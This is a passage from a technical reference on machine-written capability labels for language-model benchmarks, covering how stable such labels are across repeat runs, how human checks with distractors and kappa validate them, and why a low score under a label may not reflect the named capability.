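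In a blind comparison of the labels written with and without solutions, GPT-4.1 mini favored neither set overall. Two such different sets could look equally good for several reasons. They might describe the same capabilities in different words, which would be harmless. Each might list some of the capabilities a prompt requires and miss others, so both would be incomplete. Or GPT-4.1 mini might accept any plausible label. It did not consistently favor either set for 243 of the 600 prompts, which fits the last explanation but also the first.

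The even split also combines opposite preferences on the two benchmarks, so it isn't good evidence that the sets are interchangeable. A better test, which Arda and colleagues did not report, would cluster both sets the same way and check whether the same prompts ended up together. If they did, the difference in wording would hardly affect the scores. Otherwise, an evaluator would have two plausible sets of scores and could not choose between them by reading the labels.

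### Different groups that predict equally well

SkillEval's fit to new prompts, measured by AUC, varied by only 0.005 between 50 and 500 clusters, about as much as it varied from training alone. With 100 clusters, the main training run gave an AUC of 0.717, and five other runs with a different training setting averaged 0.7215.

This is reassuring for prediction but is little help in judging whether the groups are stable. The average cluster holds about 266 phrases when there are 50 clusters and 27 when there are 500. Since the algorithm builds large clusters by merging small ones, a weakness that is clear in one of the 500 can be averaged out in a larger one. The finer clusters did make choosing a model for each prompt somewhat more accurate, raising accuracy from 64.0% to 67.6%. The AUC probably stayed flat because it depends mostly on each prompt's difficulty, as SkillEval's results for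 new models showed, and grouping the prompts differently doesn't change their difficulty.

The groups also depend on the clustering algorithm. Arda and colleagues tried three, and the one that predicted best had the worst silhouette score, so an evaluator who relied on that score would have published different groups from the same labels. Arda and colleagues also acknowledge that they never varied the embedding model or the labelling instructions.

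### Stable scores from a fixed table

Arda and colleagues call SkillEval's ability estimates stable because they correlate at 0.96 across retrainings. The network that turns right and wrong answers into estimates starts from random values, so each training gives slightly different estimates. The researchers trained it five times and checked, for each capability, whether the 3,811 models kept the same relative levels.

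IRTNet, the rival system with unnamed abilities, had a correlation of about zero on this test, because its first ability in one training run need not correspond to its first ability in the next. Rotating the results into the best alignment raised the correlation to only 0.10 to 0.43. Fixing the Q-matrix in advance avoids this problem, since each estimate then always refers to the same prompts.

But all five trainings used the same labels, clusters and assignments. The 451 prompts under "Quadratic Formula" stayed in that column each time, whether or not they needed the formula. Swapping the names of two columns would leave the correlation at 0.96, because the network never uses the names. The correlation therefore shows that the scores are stable for a given table, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini would give the same labels if it labelled the prompts again.

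### Conclusions that depend on a cut-off

A conclusion can change even when the scores don't. Arda and colleagues counted a model as having mastered a capability if SkillEval predicted that it would answer more than half of the relevant prompts correctly. They then looked for pairs of capabilities where most models that had mastered the second had also mastered the first, but not the reverse. For example, 52 of the 55 models that had mastered dice-roll combinatorics had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered the divisibility rules had also mastered dice-roll combinatorics.

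This gave 304 links between capabilities. A cut-off of 40% gave 391 links, and 60% gave 209. Only 29 links appeared at all three cut-offs, although the labels, groups and estimates were identical. Some of these differences come from a simplifying step that removes a direct link when a third capability already connects the pair. Still, an evaluator who wanted to report a particular link would need to check it at several cut-offs.

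### Changing the labelling model

Moayeri and colleagues gave their solve-first instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo. They measured agreement as the share of labels that had a match, meaning another model had written a label for the same prompt with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85. Agreement was slightly lower than among models that only checked whether given labels were relevant, where it was above 0.9. Moayeri and colleagues think each labelling model may have left out some relevant skills.

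The measure is fairly generous because the instructions ask for broad names such as "Visual Recognition", which are easy to match even when the narrow names differ. But labels needed a similarity of 0.95 to join the same slice, so two models could agree about a prompt and still place it in different slices.

Moayeri and colleagues argue that missing labels don't distort a slice's accuracy as long as they are missing at random, but the omissions might not be random. If the labelling model labels a prompt "trigonometry" only when the trigonometry is difficult, its trigonometry slice will contain harder prompts, and every model evaluated on that slice will score lower. Comparing the slices from two labelling models would show whether this happens.

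Maimon and colleagues report that the names of their eight factors were consistent across labelling models and instructions. They tried naming the factors one at a time and all together, with and without the word "skill", and describe the interpretations as identical. But they give no measure of agreement, they edited the final names themselves, and they list sensitivity to the prompt as a limitation.

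The same factor can have different names even within one paper, which calls its seventh factor "Precision & fidelity" in one place and "Faithful Summarization & Quantitative Precision" in another. The second name makes it much clearer which tasks are involved.

Maimon and colleagues tested their factors more thoroughly than the factors' names. Removing 30% of the models at random rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. Asking for six or seven factors instead of eight made some factors merge or disappear. The factors are therefore stable when the data change a little, but their number is partly the analyst's choice.

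### Rewording an instruction and changing its meaning

Social scientists who use language models to annotate texts have measured the effect of instructions more closely. Their models usually choose from a short list of answers, while a labelling model can write any phrase, so the sizes of the effects may be different for labelling. Their task is most similar to a later step in some systems, where a model judges whether a prompt requires a capability already on a list.

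*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of rewording a definition from the effect of replacing it with a competing one. The models decided whether a text met the definition, failed it, or didn't contain enough information to tell. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5 on two of the six concepts.

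| Difference between two runs | Labels that changed, "protest" | Labels that changed, "assassination" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| Same definition, reworded | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Competing definition | 47.1% | 48.6% |

For the concept of assassination, rewording the definition changed 12.1% of labels, no more than a repeat run with unchanged wording did. Without the repeat run, an evaluator would have attributed the whole change to the wording. The repeat figures are rough because they come from only 182 annotations. Across all six concepts and three models, rewording changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of labels, and a competing definition changed between 2.9% and 61.0%.

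Instructions for capability labels can differ in the same two ways. For example, SkillEval's instructions forbid broad labels, while those of Moayeri and colleagues ask for them. These are competing definitions of a capability, so the labels would probably differ a great deal even if both systems were reliable. Readers therefore need to interpret a label together with the instructions that produced it.

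Mamaev and colleagues also found a problem with labelling many texts at once. They gave Sonnet up to 50 texts at a time, and on one set of claims about fake news it gave all 50 the same label. When they repeated the request, all 50 labels changed together. A labelling model that reads prompts in batches, as in QualEval, could make the same kind of error, and averaging over the batch would not reduce it.

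Repeat runs alone can make labels look more stable than they are. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Median kappa was 0.91 between identical runs but 0.76 when they kept the wording and changed the layout of the task, for example by showing six tweets at a time instead of one. Depending on the model and layout, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Showing tweets in batches raised that share for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction would work for all seven.

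Some rewordings change the labels much more than others. In an annotation task about investors, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms shifted the results by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Rearranging the clauses shifted them by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings, so an evaluator who tests only synonyms could miss most of the variation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that labels from 64 versions of a prompt generally varied more on texts that people also disagreed about. Prompts whose labels keep changing may therefore be ambiguous, and are worth having a person read.

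### A procedure for repeat runs

An evaluator can test all four kinds of stability without running the evaluated models again, because only the labelling and clustering change and the models' answers to the prompts stay the same.

| Number of runs | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (the labels to be published) | |
| 3 | Nothing | Everything |
| 5 | Wording and order of the instructions | Their meaning, the labelling model, the clustering |
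| 2 | The labelling model | The instructions, the clustering |
| 2 | The meaning of the instructions, for example by adding reference solutions or allowing broader labels | The labelling model, the clustering |
| 2 | The number of clusters, halved and then doubled | The published labels |

Five rewordings is in line with *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which uses five to seven versions for each annotation task. Someone should read the rewordings to confirm that they still mean the same thing. The evaluator should also record every run. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends logging the prompts, the model's name, settings such as temperature and random seed, and the outputs. Reiter and colleagues add the date, since a company can change a model without changing its name.

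Comparing the wording of labels with embedding similarity as well as the Jaccard index lets synonyms count as similar. A sample of a few hundred prompts is probably enough for this comparison. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) found that even 2% of their data was enough to show the basic pattern for most tasks. Comparing groups requires the whole benchmark, because the cluster a label joins depends on all the other labels.

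To compare the groups, the evaluator matches each published slice with the slice in the new run that has the highest Jaccard index, this time counting prompts instead of words. If a slice of 60 prompts shares 40 with its best match, which has 50 prompts, the index is 40/70, or 0.57. The evaluator then recomputes each model's accuracy on the matched slice. A model might score 45% on the published slice, between 43% and 47% in the repeat runs, and between 38% and 61% with reworded instructions. The published score should then come with the wider range.

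To test the conclusions, the evaluator writes down each claim before the runs, such as "model A is at least 10 points less accurate on multi-step deduction than on the whole benchmark", and counts the runs in which it holds. If a run has no slice that clearly matches the one in the claim, the claim fails in that run. A claim that fails in the identical repeats isn't worth publishing. One that holds in the repeats but fails under reworded instructions needs a clearer definition of the capability and another set of runs. If a claim fails only when the meaning of the instructions changes, the evaluator can still publish it alongside the instructions.

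## How should the labels be checked against human judgement?

A labelling model can give the same wrong label on every run. Neither printed example under "Quadratic Formula" needs the formula, and repeat runs would not have revealed this. Someone has to work out how to solve the prompts and compare the solutions with the label to notice the mismatch.

Three research teams have asked people to make such judgements. People accepted between 84% and 96% of the labels, but each team asked a different question and showed different material, so the percentages can't be used to rank the three systems.

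### Three published checks

Moayeri and colleagues designed their check for language models and then ran a smaller version with people. The checker reads a prompt and a list of capabilities, and marks each capability as relevant or not. Half of the list is labels that GPT-4o wrote for the prompt. The other half is distractors, wrong labels that test whether the checker accepts anything plausible. A program drew the distractors at random from the whole collection, excluding any that closely resembled one of the prompt's own labels. People checked 640 labels and judged 95.7% relevant.

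Arda and colleagues checked SkillEval's finished table instead of the phrases that went into it. For each of the 100 capabilities, they drew ten of its prompts at random, or took all of them if there were fewer than ten. This gave 780 capability-prompt pairs, with no distractors. For 652 of the pairs (83.6%), at least two of the three annotators agreed that answering the prompt required the capability.

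*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent 100 tasks in a row in each of five fields, including law and healthcare, to see whether skills from earlier tasks help with later ones. To confirm that the tasks have skills in common, the researchers had the language model Qwen3-32B label what each task requires. Two annotators then checked 50 tasks, ten from each field. For each task, they read a shuffled list of the model's labels and distractors taken from other tasks in the same field. They selected the ones they considered necessary for the task, without knowing which were the model's labels for it.

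| | Moayeri and colleagues | Arda and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 640 labels | 780 pairs of a capability and a prompt | 196 proposed labels and 165 distractors |
| Question | Is it relevant? | Does answering require it? | Is it necessary for the task? |
| Distractors | Random, from all subjects | None | From the same field |
| Proposed labels accepted | 95.7% | 83.6%, by majority | 92.6% on average, 85.2% by both annotators |
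| Distractors accepted | Not reported for people | – | 5.2% on average, 2.4% by both annotators |
| Cohen's kappa | Not reported | 0.715 | 0.790 |

Part of the gap between 95.7% and 83.6% probably comes from the wording of the question, because "requires" is a stricter standard than "relevant". For example, "Visual Recognition" is relevant to almost any prompt with an image, and Moayeri and colleagues told GPT-4o to include broad names like that.

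The labels had also been processed to different degrees. In the other two studies, people judged labels that a model had written for the specific prompt they were shown. SkillEval's annotators judged the revised names of whole clusters, so they were also checking the clustering.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

Two people who accept nearly every label will agree most of the time even if they choose carelessly, so high agreement alone doesn't show that their judgements are trustworthy. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

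Suppose two people check 100 labels. They both accept 80 and both reject 8. They disagree about the other 12, and each accepts six that the other rejects. They agree on 88% of the labels. Each of them accepts 86 labels in total, so if they had accepted labels at that rate without reading them, they would both have accepted about 74% (0.86 × 0.86) and both rejected about 2% (0.14 × 0.14). Chance alone would produce about 76% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

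κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) ≈ 0.50.

Now suppose they had both accepted 44 labels, both rejected 44, and disagreed about 12. They would again agree on 88%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.76. A list with many obviously wrong labels therefore tends to produce a higher kappa than a list of mostly good ones.

This affects the comparison between the two published kappas. Guan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.5% of their mixed list, for a kappa of 0.790. Arda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.715 but no percentage agreement. If each of their annotators accepted about 84% of the pairs, that kappa corresponds to about 92% agreement, so their annotators probably agreed more often than Guan and colleagues' did, despite the lower kappa.

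The totals that Guan and colleagues published are detailed enough to reconstruct where their annotators agreed.

| | Both accepted | Only one accepted | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 proposed labels | 167 | 29 | 0 |
| 165 distractors | 4 | 9 | 152 |

The two annotators separated the model's proposed labels from the distractors very well, but they never rejected the same proposed label. Kappa on the proposed labels alone is therefore zero or slightly below, however the 29 rejections were divided between them. With so few rejections, chance would have produced only about one shared rejection, so this is weak evidence that their standards differed. Still, the 0.790 shows only that people can tell a task's own labels from another task's. SkillEval's 0.715 comes entirely from proposed labels, so it is better evidence that people can agree about which labels are wrong.

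### How precise is 83.6%?

The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* from *n* independent judgements is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.836 × 0.164/780) ≈ 0.026.

By this formula, the true rate is plausibly between 81% and 86%.

The 780 judgements are not independent, because up to ten of them concern the same capability. If a capability has a bad name, most of its pairs will fail. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of pairs per capability (here 7.8) and ρ measures how similar the verdicts are within a capability. If ρ were 0.2, the variance would be 2.4 times as large and the margin would grow from 2.6 to about 4 points. If all the pairs under a capability always got the same verdict, the 780 pairs would be only as informative as 100, and the margin would be about 7 points.

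The wider margin applies when estimating how well SkillEval's method would label a new set of prompts with new capabilities. It isn't necessary for the existing table, because the sample covers all 100 capabilities.

Sampling the capabilities equally creates another problem for that table. "Truthfulness of Nested Statements" covers 1,880 prompts, or about 13% of all assignments, but it supplied only ten of the 780 pairs. If half of its assignments were wrong and people accepted 84% of the rest, only about 79% of the whole table would be right. An evaluator estimating how much of the table is right should weight each capability by its number of prompts.

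People seem to have accepted pairs from small capabilities less often than pairs from large ones. When Arda and colleagues averaged the acceptance rate over capabilities instead of pairs, it fell to 81.7%. Thirty-six capabilities had fewer than ten prompts each and contributed about 140 pairs in total. The two averages imply that people accepted roughly 75% of those pairs, compared with about 85% for the larger capabilities. A small capability's score is therefore less certain, both because it is based on few prompts and because a larger share of those prompts probably belong elsewhere.

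### What a yes-or-no check can miss

People who judge labels one at a time will not notice when one is missing. Moayeri and colleagues consider missing labels less harmful than wrong ones, and point out that almost any skill can be divided into smaller skills, so no list is ever complete.

That defence works better for a simple average over a slice than for a system like SkillEval. Suppose the table assigns the contract question only to deduction and omits recall. A model that reasons well but doesn't know the rule about posted acceptances will fail the question, and SkillEval will lower its estimate of the model's deduction even though the model failed for lack of knowledge.

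Guan and colleagues asked about completeness, and both annotators judged the labels at least mostly complete for 49 of the 50 tasks. But a mostly complete list can still miss a capability, and a person who has just read a plausible list may find it hard to think of anything outside it. A more demanding question would be whether someone could have every listed capability and still fail the prompt, and if so, what that person would lack. If the contract question listed only "multi-step deduction", a lawyer would immediately answer that the person might not know the postal rule.

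A yes-or-no check also approves labels that are too broad to be wrong. Every prompt requires "understanding the question", so a careful checker would always accept that label. The distractors in *ContinualSkillBench* give some evidence about how broad the labels were, because each distractor was a real label for another task in the same field. If labels such as "legal reasoning" had been common, people would have accepted many distractors. They accepted about one in twenty, which suggests that most of the labels were reasonably specific. SkillEval's check had no distractors, so to get similar evidence the evaluator would have to show people each label with some prompts from outside its slice.

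Labels that describe the topic instead of a capability are harder to catch. For example, "applying contract law" is specific, relevant to the contract question and necessary for answering it, so it would probably pass all three checks even though it only restates the subject.

### Distractors that share the topic

A distractor is useful only if rejecting it takes the kind of judgement the evaluator wants to test. Here are some invented candidate labels for the question about the posted acceptance.

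| Candidate label | Source | What a checker has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deducing a legal outcome from a sequence of events | The labelling model | The solver must work out which letter took effect first, so the label fits |
| Recognising a treble clef | Random distractor | The question has nothing to do with music |
| Calculating income tax | Distractor from the same field | The question isn't about tax |
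| Drafting contract terms that meet set conditions | Distractor from the same topic | The question asks for a decision about a contract, and the solver drafts nothing |
| Applying contract law | The topic, phrased as a capability | The label would fit every question about contracts |

People can reject the labels about the treble clef and income tax without thinking about how to answer the question, but to reject the drafting label they have to compare what two questions about contracts require. Moayeri and colleagues used distractors like the treble clef label. Many of the distractors in *ContinualSkillBench* were probably like the income tax label, because Qwen3-32B produced 318 different core skills for the 100 law tasks, so a label taken from another law task will often concern a different part of the law.

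An evaluator can find such distractors among the labels of other prompts on the same narrow topic. Someone who has solved the prompt then needs to confirm that it doesn't require the capabilities they name, because a label from a similar prompt may well apply. Both of Guan and colleagues' annotators accepted the same four distractors. The annotators may have been mistaken, but Qwen3-32B could equally have left those capabilities out.

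It is best to report acceptance rates separately for easy (random) and hard (same-topic) distractors. If people accept 3% of the random distractors but 40% of the same-topic ones, their approval of the proposed labels mostly just shows that the labels are on the right topic.

### Finding the intruder

Chang and colleagues tested topic models by asking people to spot the word that didn't belong in a list, rather than asking them directly about quality. Their program took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder, and shuffled all six. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, because people might otherwise pick it out just for being rare. Chang and colleagues gave the lists to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and counted how often they found the intruder.

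The same test works for a slice of prompts. The checker reads five prompts from the slice and one from outside it, then picks the one that doesn't belong. A random guess is right one time in six. The checker never sees the label, so the label can't influence what they look for, and a checker who tends to approve of everything can't simply approve it.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of distractors. Five chemistry prompts and one law prompt would make the test trivial, and so would five long prompts and a short one. The five should cover different subjects, and the intruder should match some of them in subject, length and format but require a different capability. For example, the evaluator could combine five mechanics problems that need conservation of momentum, each about different objects, with a problem about colliding blocks that needs conservation of energy. Chi and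 colleagues designed their physics problems on the same principle.

If the checkers find the intruder, the other five prompts share a feature that it lacks. To find out whether the label describes that feature, the evaluator can ask the checkers to name the feature in their own words before showing them the label.

Chang and colleagues also devised a test in which people read part of a document alongside several topics and pick the topic that doesn't belong. For capability labels, the checker would read one prompt with three of its labels and one intruder. This is close to what Guan and colleagues did, except that the checker has to reject exactly one label. The checker therefore can't indicate that two of the three proposed labels are also wrong, so this test works best alongside one that allows any number of rejections.

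### Asking people first

People who see a proposed label may persuade themselves that it fits. Having them judge first removes that risk. Guan and colleagues did this in another part of their study, where GPT-5.4 judged whether completing one task would help with another, answering yes, partly or no. Two annotators judged 400 cases from finance and law without seeing GPT-5.4's answers and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their answers matched GPT-5.4's in 95% of the finance cases and 83% of the law cases, or 89% overall. But the sample underrepresented "no" answers, which GPT-5.4 gave in only 46 of the 400 cases, compared with nearly half of all its judgements in those two fields.

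Independent labelling is harder when people can write any phrase they like. In *Automated Generation and Tagging of Knowledge Components from Multiple-Choice Questions*, Moore, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label 80 chemistry questions and 80 questions from a master's course on e-learning. Course developers had already given each question one label. With the better of two sets of instructions, GPT-4's label matched theirs for 56% of the chemistry questions and 35% of the e-learning questions. At least one of GPT-4's five suggestions matched for 79% and 63%, respectively. GPT-4 often found the developers' capability but chose a different one as the most important.

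Someone also has to decide what counts as a match. GPT-4 labelled two questions "Examine Boyle's Law" and "Utilize Boyle's Law", and the developers had labelled both "Apply Boyle's law". Those are easy to match. "Use Gay Lussac's law" and "Understand gas pressure-temperature relationship" are harder. The law relates a gas's pressure to its temperature, so the two labels may describe the same knowledge, but Moore and colleagues counted them as different.

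An evaluator can reduce this difficulty by having people choose from a long shared list, or by comparing groups instead of words. To compare groups, the evaluator has people sort the prompts by what they require, then measures how often people and the machine put the same two prompts together. If people also list the capabilities themselves, the evaluator can count both the machine's unsupported labels and the capabilities it missed. For example, if people list four capabilities for a prompt and the machine lists three, two of which match, then a third of the machine's labels are unsupported and it has missed half of what people found.

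These checks work only if the people doing them can solve the prompts. The students Chi and colleagues tested sorted physics problems by the objects in them because they didn't see which principle applied. SkillEval's annotators had master's degrees in engineering, which should be enough for most of the MATH problems but not for graduate-level organic chemistry. An engineer judging whether a label about isomers fits a question about an NMR spectrum may be able to tell little more than that both are about chemistry.

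Moore and colleagues recruited people with chemistry degrees and members of the e-learning course's teaching staff to compare labels. The chemists spent an average of 28 minutes on 35 questions, or 48 seconds each. That is enough time to read a multiple-choice question and two labels, but not to solve a hard prompt. For difficult benchmarks, experts should solve each prompt or read a reference solution before they judge its label.

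### Are machine-written labels as good as human-written ones?

In most studies that asked people which labels they preferred, people chose the machine's. Moore and colleagues took the questions where GPT-4 and the course developers disagreed and asked three experts in each subject to choose between the two labels. At least two of the three experts preferred GPT-4's label for 23 of 35 chemistry questions and 32 of 52 e-learning questions. The researchers had shortened GPT-4's labels to at most one and a half times the length of the developers', but they suggest that their remaining extra length and smoother wording may explain part of the preference. They also say that some of the developers' labels may have been wrong or too broad.

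The experts' individual verdicts were not very consistent. Three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, but all three agreed on 28 of the 87 questions (32%), compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The experts as a group leaned towards GPT-4, but their majority on any single question is weak evidence about which label was better.

Other studies found stronger preferences. In *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2024), seven people chose among a dataset's original label, one from GPT-4o and one from Llama 3.1. They chose the original only 5% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. This preference could reflect poor original labels as much as good new ones.

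In *Evaluation of text cluster naming with generative large language models* (2024), Preiss, Arbeit and colleagues compared human and GPT-3.5 Turbo names for groups of research abstracts and groups of clinical notes. They tried four ways of presenting a group to the model. Names from the best method scored higher than the human names on every measure of quality for both collections, but quality varied with the method and the collection. Picking the best of four methods after seeing the ratings gives the model an advantage, so an evaluator should choose the method on one sample of groups and compare its names with human names on another.

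A preference test favours labels that read well. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* instead tests whether a label helps people identify the right group. Annotators saw a cluster's most cited papers and most common journals, then chose its label from four options. The three wrong options came from random clusters in the same field. The test covered 50 clusters in each field. It compared phrases written by ChatGPT with lists of twelve key terms that a program extracted, so it doesn't show how the model compares with human writers.

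| Field | Correct with ChatGPT's label | Correct with key terms |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 78% | 70% |
| Cancer research | 82% | 90% |
| Artificial intelligence | 90% | 92% |
| Applied and developmental psychology | 82% | 94% |

The less readable lists did slightly better overall. The annotators, who were members of the research team, said that with key terms they mostly looked for words that also appeared in the papers' titles. For one cluster, "abscisic", from the name of a plant hormone, was enough. A matching test on capability labels would have the same weakness, because a label that repeats a prompt's words would be easy to match even if it named the wrong capability. The annotators also found some clusters difficult, and two who labelled the same 50 plant biology clusters agreed on 38.

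Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, measured how much people learned about a collection from its topics. Language models wrote more readable topics than older methods, but the researchers concluded that the models still needed human help to describe a large collection.

Arda and colleagues compared SkillEval's 100 capabilities with 406 Common Core mathematics standards on breadth and variety as well as clarity. A model rated the capabilities as slightly narrower than the standards, at 2.26 against 2.72. The capabilities were also more varied, with an average dissimilarity of 0.83 against 0.76, which is unsurprising because they range from chemistry to word limits while the standards cover only mathematics. Like the clarity ratings, these figures concern only the descriptions.

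Comparing how people and machines group the same prompts avoids the influence of style. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2025), in *KCluster*, did this for three sets of multiple-choice questions that experts had already sorted by skill. In their simplest method, Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, names the concept that each question tests, and questions with the same name form a group. In KCluster, the groups come first. For questions *q* and *r*, the program calculates

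log P(*q* | *r*) − log P(*q*),

which is how much more probable the text of *q* becomes, according to Phi-2, when *r* comes before it. It averages this with the same quantity for the opposite order, and an algorithm then groups questions that make each other more probable. Each group takes the concept name of its most central question. The agreement figures below are adjusted Rand indices, on which identical groups score 1.

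| Questions | Expert categories | Groups from Phi-2's names | Agreement with experts | KCluster's groups | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,701 school questions | 99 | 549 | 0.65 | 198 | 0.66 |
| 630 from an e-learning course, 2022 | 101 | 371 | 0.28 | 114 | 0.46 |
| 497 from the same course, 2023 | 75 | 298 | 0.29 | 92 | 0.44 |

Most of the simplest method's disagreement with the experts came from splitting their categories rather than mixing them. For one category about the redundancy principle in teaching, Phi-2 produced four names, including "redundancy", "redundancy principle" and "the redundancy principle". A person who checked these names one at a time would accept them all. The problem appears only in the scores, because each group is smaller than it should be.

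Expert categories can be wrong too, so Wei and colleagues also tested which grouping best predicted students' answers on the 2022 course. KCluster's average error was 0.4227, compared with 0.4236 for the best expert categories, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The names Phi-2 wrote for each question separately did worse, at 0.4295. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components* (2025) reports a similar result on 646 questions. Even after the researchers merged similar labels, the model's set had between 273 and 511 labels and an error of about 0.426, while 101 expert labels gave 0.4206. Language models seem able to group questions about as usefully as experts do, but labels written one question at a time are less reliable, even though people like how they read.

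### When can a model replace the human checker?

GPT-4o wrote 690,000 labels for Moayeri and colleagues, too many for people to read. They had three other models check a sample, and those models accepted 94.1% of the labels. People who checked 640 labels agreed with the models 92.8% of the time, and Moayeri and colleagues concluded that the automatic check was reliable.

It is unclear whether the 92.8% agreement includes distractors. If it covers only the 640 proposed labels, it is lower than the 95.7% a program would get by accepting every label, since people rejected about 28 of them. If it also includes an equal number of distractors, it is far above chance, but much of the agreement comes from cases like the treble clef. Either way, the figure isn't evidence that the models reject the labels that people reject, which is the reason for having a checker.

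Moayeri and colleagues also found that the checking models accepted GPT-4o's labels about equally often whether or not GPT-4o had answered the prompt correctly. They take this as a sign that the labels remain sound on hard prompts. Another possible explanation is that the checking models couldn't solve those prompts either and accepted whatever sounded plausible. To decide between the two, experts would have to check the labels on the prompts GPT-4o got wrong.

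Using a model to decide which prompts fit a label is riskiest when the same model wrote the label, as GPT-4o did in Moayeri and colleagues' search experiment. A model from another company is less likely to favour GPT-4o's phrasing, but it learned from similar text and may make the same mistakes. Miller and Alexander found that ChatGPT agreed well with human reviewers about clusters of short texts, and they suggested using such models when nobody has time to validate clusters by hand. But both ChatGPT and the reviewers saw common themes in random clusters, so a model can agree with people because it makes the same errors.

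How good a model checker needs to be also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Guan and colleagues used two automatic methods to decide which pairs of labels meant the same thing. One compared embeddings, and the other asked the language model Gemma-3-12B whether the two skills did the same job. The two sets of matched pairs had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.18. Yet both methods showed that neighbouring tasks in the benchmark shared more skills than tasks in a random order. A checker that is often wrong about individual labels can still support a conclusion about averages, provided its errors don't favour one side, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a particular label is right.

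Before relying on a model to check labels, an evaluator should therefore measure how often the model rejects labels that people have rejected. Estimating this to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 rejected labels. At the rejection rate in Moayeri and colleagues' study, people would have to check more than 2,000 labels to find that many. Adding deliberately wrong labels on the right topic takes less work, but they need to resemble the labelling model's real mistakes.

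Arda and colleagues already have enough material for such a test. Their annotators rejected 128 of the 780 pairs. Someone could give all 780 to a model from a different family than GPT-4o mini, with reference solutions where they exist, and compare its verdicts with the annotators'. If it rejected 115 of the 128 and few of the other 652, it could reasonably check the remaining 13,000 or so assignments, with people reading the ones it rejected. If it rejected only 60 of the 128, more than half of the bad assignments would get through, and people would have to keep checking the capabilities whose scores they plan to report.

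## What can a low score under a label tell us about a model?

Suppose experts have read every prompt under "multi-step deduction" and agree that each one requires it. A model answers 30% of those prompts correctly and 70% of the rest of the benchmark. Even though the label is correct, the low score doesn't prove that the model is bad at deduction. The scoring may have rewarded something other than deduction, the prompts may also require another capability that the model lacks, or the model may have scored low by chance because there were few prompts.

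### A low rank for refusing

Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree to sort 44,230 user requests from Chatbot Arena into a tree. They then ranked 64 models on each branch by applying Elo, a rating system from chess, to the public's votes. On the branch named "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are much stronger models.

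GPT-4 scored low on this branch because voters marked it down for refusing requests. Zeng and colleagues noticed that many of the requests were toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the requests on this branch, compared with 4.7% in the whole collection, and the tool is known to miss many toxic requests. When one answer was toxic and the other wasn't, voters on this branch chose the toxic answer 87% of the time and the other answer 3% of the time, and the rest were ties.

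The label may have been accurate. EvalTree's labelling model read each request and an answer from the strongest model that had responded to it. For a toxic request, that answer was probably often a refusal or a careful reply, which "ethical communication" describes well. If so, GPT-4 ranked low because it did what the label describes.

It is less clear how much of the ranking the toxic requests explain. The percentages, 86.84% and 97.37% with ties included, match 33 and 37 out of 38 votes, so they may come from very few votes. About four-fifths of the branch's requests were not flagged. Removing the toxic requests and ranking the models again would show how much difference they made, but Zeng and colleagues don't report doing this.

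The instructions given to the evaluated models can also lower a score. Moayeri and colleagues told every model to "Be concise" and, on multiple-choice prompts, to give only the letter. They used one simple instruction so that no model would have an advantage, and they acknowledge that better instructions can raise accuracy. But a prompt about molar mass requires several steps of arithmetic, and a model that followed the instruction strictly would have to do them without writing anything down. Some of Gemini's 18% lead on those prompts could reflect differences in how the three models followed the instruction. An evaluator can easily check this by rerunning the low-scoring slice and letting the models show their work.

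A low score can also result from the answer format rather than the capability named in the label. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends grouping prompts into slices by both their output constraints and the operations needed to solve them. A model that solves chemistry problems but ignores the required format would then score low only on the slices with that format.

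### When a prompt needs two capabilities

One prompt in SkillEval's data is a puzzle about people trading books. It is labeled with two capabilities, tracking a sequence of events and tracking which object each person holds. Arda and colleagues grouped the models by which of these capabilities they had mastered, according to SkillEval's estimates, and compared the groups' accuracy on the puzzle. They did the same for the prompt about word counts and Urdu from the start of this reference.

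| Capabilities mastered | Book-trading puzzle | Word-count and Urdu prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 93% |
| Only one | 33% or 22%, depending on which | 97% with word counts, 42% with Urdu |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

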